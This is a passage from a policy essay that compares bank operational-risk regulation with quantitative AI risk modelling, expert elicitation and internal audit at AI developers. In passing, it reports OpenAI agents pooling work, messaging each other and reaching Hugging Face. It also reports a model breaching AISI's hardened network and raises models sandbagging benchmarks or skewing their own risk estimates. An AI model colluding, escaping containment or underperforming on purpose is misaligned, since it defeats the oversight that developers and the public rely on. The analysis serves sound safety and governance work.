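This made it hard for a bank to tell which losses were relevant to it. After regulators fined several banks for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the fines entered the pool, and banks that had never helped set the rate could see their capital requirements rise. Ames and colleagues remark that such a bank can see the pooled data as an infection. In the example above, adding one $2 billion fine from another bank to the 100 losses lowers the estimated index from 1.3 to about 1.2 and raises the thousand-year loss from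 $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion.

California's anonymised yearly report on AI safety incidents may involve the same trade-off. If it omits what happened as well as the company's name, other developers will not be able to tell whether the same thing could happen to them.

### Scenario workshops

The Basel Committee allowed banks to rely more on scenarios where losses were few and the loss distribution had a heavy tail. *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009), the Committee's survey of 42 banks that used the approach or were preparing to, found that 90% held workshops to develop scenarios. Managers and risk specialists studied past losses, imagined a severe event such as a large unauthorised trade, and estimated how often it might happen and what it would cost. The bank could then turn these estimates into points on a loss curve.

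The survey also asked which of five known biases the banks explicitly tried to correct.

| Bias | Effect on an expert's estimate | Banks addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Reads too much into a handful of events | 40% |
| Motivational bias | Shifts the estimate because of a stake in the result | 33% |
| Availability | Overrates events that are recent or personally familiar | 31% |
| Partition dependence | Spreads probability evenly over whatever categories the questionnaire offers | 26% |
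| Anchoring | Stays too close to a figure in the question or the briefing papers | 26% |

According to the survey report, anchoring tends to make estimates of extreme losses too low. Motivational bias probably lowers them too, since a manager whose department must pay for extra capital has a reason to understate possible losses.

US regulators warned in the *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS, 2011) that imagined losses are difficult to combine credibly with real ones. In the example, an imagined $2 billion loss would change the tail index as much as a real one. The regulators suggested that banks could put the scenarios into a separate model and use it to check the main one. They also wanted people independent of the workshop to challenge its estimates. According to Ames and colleagues, the industry believed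 that regulators would let scenarios raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it.

Ames and colleagues still think the workshops were valuable, because experts who discussed a possible loss often noticed how to prevent it. A bank could then act to prevent the loss even if the probability attached to the scenario was worthless. The reverse stress test that might have led OpenAI to check its isolated test environments before July would also have been useful without a reliable probability.

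### Why the Basel Committee gave up

Some specialists had doubted for years that any bank could meet the thousand-year standard. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether the available data were sufficient and found many of the problems "insurmountable". Central Banking reported in *Basel’s ‘99.9% standard’ for op risk is unreliable, says ORX chief* that Giulio Mignola, who chaired ORX and so knew the largest pool of loss data well, told a London conference that the standard was fundamentally flawed.

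The Basel Committee proposed abolishing the approach in March 2016 and adopted the change in December 2017. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explained that the models were complex and so varied that nobody could compare one bank's result with another's, which had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adds that some banks had held too little capital for the losses they suffered around the financial crisis, and that internal models could not easily predict fines for misconduct. According to Ames and colleagues, US regulators fined financial institutions $31.3 billion in 2012 and $61.7 billion in 2014. The models also assumed that losses were independent, but many of the legal claims that followed the crisis came from one widespread practice, careless mortgage lending.

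The Committee also pointed to an incentive problem with internal models in general. A bank that calculates its own minimum capital requirement benefits from a low answer. AI developers have a similar incentive when their own risk estimates determine whether they may release a model.

The replacement multiplies a measure of the bank's income, which rises with its size, by a factor based on the bank's own losses over the previous ten years. It does not require the bank to estimate a thousand-year loss.

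### The case for keeping the models

Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to standardise the internal models instead of abolishing them. They applied the formula proposed in 2016 to a thousand years of simulated losses for banks whose underlying risk never changed, and found that a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. In another example, splitting a bank into two identical halves cut the total requirement from €5.77 billion to €5.39 billion without changing the underlying business. They also argued that a single formula for all banks does not account for how each one operates and gives managers little information about their risks. The IIF and GFMA, two financial industry associations, also objected that the formula's effect on a bank might have little to do with its actual operational risks.

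These defects are real, and the formula does reward luck, but a twofold swing is smaller than the range of answers the old models could produce from the same data. The defenders' argument is stronger about understanding risk than about measuring it. A bank can still model its operational risks for its own use, and its staff have less reason to skew the inputs now that the results don't affect required capital.

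Ames and colleagues suggested compromises before the Committee decided. Regulators, who see every bank's data, could set the shape of the tail and let each bank estimate only the typical size of its losses. Or a bank could estimate a less extreme loss and multiply it by a factor the regulator chose. In the example, the largest loss the bank should expect in one year out of 20 is about $34 million at an index of 1.5 and about $120 million at 1.1, less than four times as much. The thousand-year loss would still be uncertain, but that uncertainty would be in the regulator's factor, which everyone could see and no bank could adjust.

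### Thirty years without a catastrophe

Banks could extrapolate from thousands of small losses. AI developers have had a few near misses and no catastrophes, so they cannot estimate a tail index. It is also unclear whether small AI incidents and catastrophes follow the same distribution. For example, a company could not use records of customer data leaks, however many it had, to estimate how many people an engineered virus would kill.

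The absence of catastrophes does contain some information. If the chance of one is *p* per company per year, the chance of *n* company-years without any is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This equals 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, so the record rules out higher rates at the 95% confidence level. Ten developers that have each gone three years without a catastrophe have 30 company-years between them, which excludes only rates above about 10% a year. At that rate, the ten together would cause about one catastrophe every year. To exclude rates above the bankers' one in a thousand, they would need 300 years without a catastrophe.

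Ames and colleagues similarly point out that when losses are rare and severe, a bank's own record cannot show whether it managed its risks well or was lucky.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the years are alike. The Basel Committee told banks that old losses are most relevant when they clearly relate to current activities and technology, and required them to check whether they do. AI companies replace their models several times a year. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardened company network, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, so an uneventful year with Sol is very weak evidence about the risk of a year with Astra.

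Suppose, as an illustration, that the risk doubles every year. Three years without a catastrophe at ten companies would then be compatible with a risk of about one in three per company in the fourth year, instead of one in ten. If safeguards are improving faster than capabilities, the risk could be falling, and an estimate based on the past record would be too high. Nobody can tell which is happening from the absence of catastrophes alone, without evidence about the models and safeguards themselves.

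This is also a reason not to copy the formula that replaced the AMA. Under the 2016 version, a very large bank with no recorded losses would have received a discount of up to 46% on its capital requirement. An AI regulator using the same rule would give nearly every developer the discount for having a clean record, which is almost no evidence that its risk is low.

### Insurers step back

Insurers, whose business depends on loss records, have reacted to the missing data by declining to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that more than 60 US property and liability insurers applied this year to exclude AI from their policies. It cites a finding by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

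The paper applies a test of insurability with nine criteria. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three outright: insurers cannot estimate how often losses will happen, how large the worst could be, or see which models a customer runs and whether its controls exist. Most of the other criteria are under strain. Specialist insurers sell some cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, which is less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's threshold.

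The exclusions mostly concern ordinary business liability, such as lawsuits over a chatbot's bad advice, so they aren't evidence of how likely insurers think a catastrophe is. They do show that the industry is far from being able to price one. Under Trout's proposal for compulsory catastrophe insurance, insurers would have to cover something much harder to price than the everyday losses many of them now want to avoid.

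CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the confidential reporting system in US aviation. This would help insurers price common losses. For catastrophes, the banks' experience suggests that even 350,000 recorded losses may leave the risk of the largest losses uncertain, and that descriptions of the events may be more useful than the totals. Insurers can also make up for some of the missing records by testing AI systems themselves. Munich Re, for instance, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated.

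### Scenarios from small samples

Statisticians have been looking for ways to do more with short records. The method in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) starts with 250 to 1,000 observations of the factors that drive losses, such as the damage to each property that a group of reinsurers covers. It then makes every observation more extreme, stretching the largest factors the most. With a stretch of two, values of 9 and 2 become 18 and about 2.8. The analyst calculates the loss for each stretched observation and keeps the observations whose losses exceed a chosen threshold.

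Stretching every factor equally, or inventing a combination by hand, could produce disasters that would almost never happen. Deo proves that, for sufficiently extreme losses, this method preserves the combinations of factors most likely to cause them. In simulations, it closely reproduced losses that occur one time in a thousand, even though a sample of 250 would usually contain no such loss. A standard statistical model with the same inputs but a simpler description of how the factors move together produced no loss that large in 100,000 attempts.

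However, the method needs more than a small sample. Its theory covers only factors with fairly light tails, which excludes the Pareto curves in the bank example. Deo also tested it only on simulated data, where the right answer was known.

An AI developer could meet the first requirement by recording each day how many people tried to get round its filters, what share of dangerous requests the filters missed and how much of its agents' work went unmonitored. It would have 250 observations in less than a year. But the method also needs a loss function, a formula that converts each day's figures into an amount of harm. The contracts provide one for a network of reinsurers. No contract specifies how many deaths would follow if an AI developer's filters missed twice as many dangerous requests on a day when monitoring was also down, so the developer would have to build the loss function from an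 understanding of how an attack or a loss of control would unfold.

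## Modelling AI catastrophes without loss records

Banks could start from their own past losses. Two proposals from December 2025 try to estimate the risk of AI disasters without such records. Researchers at SaferAI, whose criteria Stelling and colleagues used to score safety frameworks, would break each disaster into steps and ask experts how likely each step is. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues would have one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group, such as insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each would be.

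### From test scores to losses

AI developers mostly measure what their models can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats a test score as only one input to a risk estimate, because it does not show who would misuse an ability, against whom, or how much harm would follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate that harm using test scores.

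Analysts first choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They break each scenario into quantities that somebody could estimate, and set values for a world without AI from crime statistics and past cases. Experts then estimate how AI models of different abilities would change those values, and a computer combines the answers. For a deliberate attack, the calculation is:

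expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Like Anthropic's misalignment formula, this is a simple product, but it is more detailed because the probability of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack. For hacking, the researchers take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that includes getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. They assume that an attacker who fails at any stage fails altogether.

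In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured AI ability with Cybench and with BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They asked the experts questions of the form "if this is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve, how likely are criminals who use it to succeed at this stage?" When a new AI model comes out, analysts can look up the answers that match its score without asking the experts again.

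### A ransomware attack with and without AI

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group gets into a small company's network through a flaw in internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the company's own copy and demands payment. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Input | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
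| Criminal groups | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 26% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 40% | 1.6 | 30% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 14% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Chance of stealing and encrypting the data | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 | 6% |
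| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $95 million | 4.8 | 100% |

Each input less than doubles, but together they raise the loss almost fivefold. Because the inputs multiply, the researchers use logarithms to divide the increase among them. Getting in accounts for log 1.6 ÷ log 4.75, or 30%, of the increase, which makes it the most important input here. If the AI model gave no help at that stage, the expected loss would be $59 million instead of $95 million.

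In the study, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The expected loss from phishing by amateurs rose the most, because AI models were already good at writing personal emails and researching victims. The input that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Among the stages of an attack, AI tended to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied a lot.

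The researchers also estimated losses from an AI model able to solve every task in both benchmarks, and these were considerably higher. Such a model was hypothetical in October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Since GPT-6 Astra has broken into AISI's hardened network in every completed run, the higher estimates are probably the better guide now.

Both sets of estimates describe inherent risk, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, either by defeating its safeguards or because anyone can download it. Their baseline is a world without AI, so they do not show the marginal risk of one developer's model when rivals offer similar help. A developer would need to account for the share of dangerous requests that get past its filters and the help that attackers could get elsewhere.

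### Drawing the numbers at random

Because nobody knows these inputs exactly, experts give a best guess for each one, the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Software turns these answers into a curve showing how likely each value is.

A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value for each input from its curve, multiplies the values and records the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The results show how likely each size of loss is, so an analyst can read off the average loss or the chance that losses will exceed, say, $1 billion in a year. In this study, each run uses one randomly chosen expert's curves for all the inputs. Mixing one expert's pessimistic figures with another's optimistic ones would partly cancel the errors and make the result look more certain than it is.

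The range an expert gives can matter as much as the best guess. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 75 groups would use AI for ransomware, but the number could be as low as 40 or as high as 400. The study's curve for quantities has an average of (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6, which is 123 here if the expert is sure of the limits. Using 123 groups instead of 75 raises the expected loss in the example from $95 million to $156 million, although the expert's best guess is still 75.

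The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers and the damage have no obvious upper limit. For a catastrophe, damage is also the input people have the least experience with.

A more serious weakness for modelling catastrophes is that the simulation's curves show how unsure experts are about the average attack, not how much attacks differ from one another. If one ransomware attack in 100,000 spread to hospitals across a continent, it might do more harm than all the others together, but an estimate of typical damage would hardly reflect it. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates risk when losses have such a heavy tail. They recommend modelling the tail separately, which brings back the problem the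 banks could not solve.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has four stages, and experts give an attacker using AI a 50% chance of getting through each one. If the stages are independent, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. But the experts may have said 50% because they don't know how good the AI model is. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, giving the attacker an 80% chance at every stage, or weak, giving a 20% chance. The average for each stage is still 50%, but the attack now succeeds about 21% of the time, because an attacker with a strong model gets through all four stages about 41% of the time.

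A Bayesian network can do this calculation for larger problems. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each box has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. In this example, arrows run from a box for the AI model's strength to boxes for the four stages. If a test shows that the model is strong, an analyst can enter that result, and the estimated probability that the whole attack succeeds rises from 21% to 41%. The analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If an attack succeeds, the probability that the model is strong rises from 50% to more than 99%.

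The networks in the cyber study are simpler. The benchmark score is the common cause, and the researchers ask experts to estimate each stage assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Both choices account for some of the dependence between stages. The study does not model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals.

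The most worrying common cause is a benchmark score that is too low, either because testers failed to bring out everything an AI model can do or because the model deliberately underperformed. Every estimate based on that score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, once included, would outweigh any other input. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is meant to rule out the same possibility, so the new method would still have one of the old one's main uncertainties.

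Adding every link between inputs is impractical. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that five inputs have ten possible pairwise links and ten inputs have 45. Most current risk models assume the inputs are independent. The probability tables also grow quickly, since a box with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

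### Nine experts and five imitations

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The researchers used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a structured form of expert elicitation. Each expert first made estimates alone and explained their reasoning. The experts then discussed their differences in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and made a second set of estimates in private. Private estimates make it less likely that the most senior or confident person will determine the group's answer.

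Each expert had to give about 50 estimates per round for the small-company ransomware scenario alone. One expert's figure for an attacker with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI model was. The simulation weights all nine experts equally, so one careless answer affects a ninth of the runs.

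Checking the numbers makes mistakes of this kind easier to catch. In an experiment with an expert reviewer, the researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one reviewer and existing kinds of crime. A reviewer would have much less evidence to judge estimates for an engineered epidemic or a loss of control over AI.

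Using human experts for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, simulate five cybersecurity specialists. The main results for these scenarios therefore come from the model's estimates, which one human expert checked for implausible values.

For the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

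In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the language model's estimates implied that 2025 AI would reduce the expected loss. The explanation in its output was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But the researchers found that its ranges were also often narrower than the baseline ranges. In the earlier example, narrowing the range for the number of groups from 40–400 to 60–90 would lower the average from 123 to 75, even with the best guess unchanged at 75. AI would then appear to reduce the number of groups by 39%.

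The five simulated specialists agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since they were all the same model. Some of the experts at the workshop wanted to test such substitutes further, because few people understand both AI and a field like biology. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a language model would be judging the dangers of systems like itself, and that a more capable one might realise what its estimates were for and skew them. A cautious compromise would be to use language models to identify which inputs matter most, and to consult human experts only on those.

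### Pricing attacks that never happened

In 2024, the US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. The hypothetical bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carried about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but an insurer that knows the street corner and the wind direction can look up which of its customers are in the contaminated area.

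Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose to do this continuously for AI. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, would write a detailed scenario. Underwriters would estimate its yearly probability and the damage it would cause. The agency would add the result to a running estimate of the total risk, publish it with the scenario, and start on the next one. In one of the paper's sample scenarios, a terrorist uses an AI model to develop a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers on the New York subway.

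The Atlanta exercise asks insurers what an attack would cost them but not how likely it is, so it is a precedent for only half of this. Insurers have records of the buildings and workers they cover, but not of how many people would attempt an AI-assisted attack or how often they would succeed. The underwriters would need something like Murray and colleagues' method to estimate the probability. The agency's stories could supply new scenarios for that method, so the two proposals would work better together.

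### The value of a story

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. In their mathematical model, catastrophes of each type arrive at random at a constant average rate. Each type's expected yearly loss is its frequency multiplied by its average damage, and the total expected loss is the sum across types. Every new scenario moves one catastrophe from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can estimate it.

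Suppose the process has produced three scenarios, with these invented figures:

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a city's power grid | 1 in 50 | $2 billion | $40 million |
| Collapse of a national payment system | 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $500 million |
| Total | | | $640 million |

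An analyst who looks only at past events would miss most of this expected loss. In the model, the analyst still has a probability *π* of noticing each imagined risk, so the expected loss missed is (1 − *π*) × frequency × damage, summed over all the risks. If *π* is 25%, the analyst misses $480 million of the $640 million. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary from year to year. Nearly all the variation in the table comes from the epidemic, which causes no losses in most years and $500 billion in a very bad one.

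One of the paper's three main conclusions from the model is that the people who write the scenarios should not also estimate them. A writer who has spent weeks on a story about the end of civilisation may come to find it likely, while an independent underwriter can give it a very low probability. This protection depends on the underwriters not overestimating the risk themselves. If they put the epidemic at one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the total would rise from $640 million to $5.1 billion, and a regulator might ban a technology because of one mistaken figure. In the model, such false alarms are more likely early on, when the average includes few other scenarios.

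Carpenter and colleagues also conclude that the agency should work on several types of risk at once. Losses add up across categories, so each category an analyst ignores adds another error. Underwriters may also learn less from a tenth story about car bombs than from a first story about the payment system.

They also conclude that scenarios should be detailed, or "thick". In the model, more detailed scenarios take more work to write but make the estimates of damage less erratic. The detail also shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. In the subway scenario, the authorities could have monitored AI models for requests like the terrorist's and then checked laboratories for the materials. As with the banks' scenario workshops, identifying these opportunities would be useful even if the estimated probability were badly wrong.

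The mathematics supports the proposal less than it may seem to. It shows how much an analyst who does not speculate would miss if the underwriters were right, but not that they are right. The model defines the analyst's "bias" as the distance from the underwriters' estimate, not from the truth, and assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging damage average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerated AI risks, an analyst who ignored their scenarios could be closer to the truth.

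### Scenarios nobody writes

Both proposals cover only disasters that somebody has thought of. Murray and colleagues' types of attacker, target and method allowed 560 combinations, which they cut to nine, partly by favouring attacks that had been common in the past. They think this reasonable for estimates covering the next 12 months, but it is a poor way to look for new kinds of catastrophe. None of the nine attackers is an AI agent acting without human instructions, and the study counts only economic damage.

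According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants therefore thought that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound. A lower bound is enough for comparing protections, but a developer cannot use it to show that its risk is acceptable. If the nine scenarios made up half the real risk, a developer just under its tolerance on those nine would be at nearly twice the tolerance overall.

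Dark speculation addresses this problem more directly, since its purpose is to lengthen the list. But scenario writers may prefer dramatic stories, or ones that resemble past events. They might have overlooked something as undramatic as OpenAI's July breach, in which agents pooled their work because they could not solve a set of test problems. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using several teams with different backgrounds and checking how they come up with their scenarios.

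Publishing the scenarios is also risky, because terrorists could learn from them and a misaligned AI system that had read them might choose a route that was not on the list. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for companies and governments to learn from one another.

### How forecasters have done

Expert elicitation is of little use if the experts are bad at predicting AI. AISI routinely tests the newest models, yet it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network, and two did. One missed forecast is weak evidence about experts in general, but it shows that the pace of AI progress can surprise even well-informed ones.

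Such surprises are a particular problem if most experts share them, because the method relies on averaging. If nine experts make independent errors, averaging their answers cuts the typical error to about a third. If they all underestimate by half, the average is also too low by half, and a larger panel would not help. An expert who was surprised by the speed of AI progress may also have given too narrow a range, which would make the simulation produce too few extreme outcomes.

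It is also unclear who should be on the panel. According to Jackson and colleagues, workshop participants thought superforecasters might partly replace scarce specialists, since some do about as well as specialists on certain kinds of estimate. But there were doubts that this would hold for questions as technical and new as those about AI risk. A panel could include both groups and publish their estimates separately to show where they disagreed.

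AISI misjudged how fast AI would advance, but much of Murray and colleagues' method does not depend on that speed. Their experts estimate what would happen if an AI model could solve a certain task. If such a model arrives two years early, the estimate still applies, though defenders will have had less time to prepare. We cannot tell from a missed forecast about timing whether experts also underestimate the harm that a given ability would cause. They could just as easily overestimate it, for example by forgetting how often criminals fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's help, believing that it had made them faster when they had worked more slowly with it.

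### What modellers have not solved

Jackson and colleagues consider validation one of the least developed parts of the field. Analysts cannot check a model of an AI catastrophe against past events, as they can with a flood model, and waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat the purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims hide attacks, reports of damage differ widely, and investigators often cannot tell whether the attackers used AI.

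Parts of a risk model are easier to test. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with an AI model and others without it. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before such studies and then compare them with the results. One of their risk models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that combine theft and encryption, enough for security firms to notice. If AI reaches that level and the increase does not appear, something in the risk model is wrong. A company that rates its risk "low" has not made a prediction that can be checked this way.

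Until such tests exist, estimates risk looking more precise than they are. If each of the four main inputs to the $95 million figure in the ransomware example could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the total could easily be wrong by a factor of four if the errors were independent, and would be wrong by a factor of 16 if all four inputs were off by a factor of two in the same direction. Workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, since extra steps can make a result look more accurate while adding more guesses. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

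Participants also expected the field to need several risk models built on different assumptions, as in climate science. If two models give different estimates of total risk but both show that the same safeguard would help most, a developer can act on that result. Risk models go out of date as defences and AI models change. Participants generally thought that analysts should update risk models when something important happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, not only at fixed intervals.

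Jackson and colleagues do not name any developer that uses such a quantitative risk model in its own decisions. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm and may have a model of this kind internally, but there is no public evidence that any developer uses one to decide whether to train or release an AI model.

A developer could still use part of the method now to compare safeguards. In the ransomware example, the number of criminal groups and the damage per attack are the hardest inputs to estimate, but they scale the total equally whichever safeguard the developer chooses. Whether there are 75 groups or 750, blocking the AI model's help with breaking in would cut the loss by more than a third, and blocking its help with getting administrator rights would cut it by a fifth. But the developer would need to know the number of groups to decide whether the remaining risk was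 acceptable.

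## Review separate from management

At the leading AI developers, the people who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable also run the business. They may judge it well, but each time they refuse to go ahead, the company loses revenue and rivals can catch up. Banks have the same problem with their lenders and traders, and employ other people to check them.

### The three lines

Bankers call this arrangement the "three lines". The first line is the loan officers, traders and other staff who take risks to earn money and are responsible for controlling those risks. The second is a risk department that sets limits and monitors whether the business keeps to them. The third is the internal auditors, who check the work of both and report to the board of directors, so the chief executive cannot easily suppress their findings.

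Suppose a bank's loan officers approve hundreds of mortgages in a town that depends on one factory. The risk department should notice that the bank has lent too much there. An internal auditor would test whether the department checks for this kind of problem, and might find that it has been using house prices from two years ago. The auditor can't cancel mortgages, but has power because the directors listen and can overrule or replace the chief executive.

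At frontier AI developers, the teams that build and sell models roughly correspond to the business, and the safety teams that test the models roughly correspond to the risk department. Internal audit is rarer, and most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored left it out.

### Effective challenge

The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on bank models, known as SR 11-7, uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. A "model" here is a statistical or economic method of estimating something, such as loan losses. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving the model has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the mathematics lacks competence. Even a competent reviewer with the right incentives may achieve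 nothing if managers can ignore the objections.

In April 2026, three US regulators replaced this guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the idea of effective challenge but loosened the guidance in other ways. The old text had no size threshold, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out, while the new one is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators also left out generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and fast-changing.

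SR 26-2 also states that the quality of a review depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how the bank organises its risk management. This is partly right, because a separate department can't review a model well if it doesn't understand it. But outsiders can find out whom a reviewer reports to much more easily than they can judge the rigour of the review. The public sees very little of the reviews inside AI companies, so it has more reason than a bank supervisor to care about reporting lines.

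An AI developer's closest equivalent to a bank's model is its assessment of its own risk. The regulators' guidance excludes simple arithmetic from its definition of a model, so Anthropic's misalignment formula, which multiplies three verbal ratings, would probably not count as one. The guidance would be more useful for its advice that banks look for assumptions shared by several models, since one error could then undermine all of them. Anthropic's claim that its AI models lack strong covert capabilities is such an assumption, so a reviewer with limited time should start there.

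### An internal auditor for AI

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what the third line might look like at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a yearly plan for the board to approve, and the auditors would report to the board.

| Level | What auditors would check | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost |
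|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal a model's real abilities and filters hold up under attack | Fast | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, what the board learns and whether the company follows its own framework | Slowest | Low |

No single level of audit is enough. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident procedures, but in 2017 hackers stole its data through a known flaw it had not fixed. Equifax could have done well in an audit of governance alone.

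Both of the big failures of 2026 were in systems and governance, and tests of the models themselves, which get most of the attention, would have caught neither. An auditor who tried Anthropic's biological filters on every platform where the models ran would have had a good chance of finding the gap. At OpenAI, an auditor could have asked how a warning from one team reaches the leaders who need it. Neither job requires much knowledge of machine learning.

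Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year, but a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. If a fault begins at a random time and the next audit always catches it, it lasts six months on average with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly ones. But answering auditors' questions every quarter would take up a lot of the safety staff's time. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits of governance, more frequent audits of areas that change quickly, and continuous automated checks on systems such as access controls.

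Auditors can also do a rapid review of an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started one in late May, when its staff first noticed agents exchanging messages, the review would have ended at about the time the agents reached Hugging Face. Internal audit is better suited to finding persistent weaknesses than to stopping an emergency.

Auditors who are employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may think they are reviewing their own work, and an auditor who helped design a safeguard should not inspect it. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company must send it sensitive material, and the firm may also want to sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each one sees.

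Access is the hardest part of independent review. Auditors can learn what a company intends from its organisation charts and policies, but they need interviews, incident records and technical logs to find out what it does. At Boeing, audits showed that staff were systematically failing to follow documented procedures for the 737 MAX. The most revealing AI material, above all model weights, is also the most dangerous to leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and supervised, time-limited sessions for viewing such material. Where these are impossible, auditors should state plainly that they can offer only limited assurance.

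The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign someone to check their risk management and to report the results to the board or its equivalent. It does not require an audit department, so a company could give the job to a safety team that otherwise reports to the chief executive.

### Who decides at each developer

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then send the report, the decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up that can elect directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if comparisons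 with competitors' risks play a major role in the decision.

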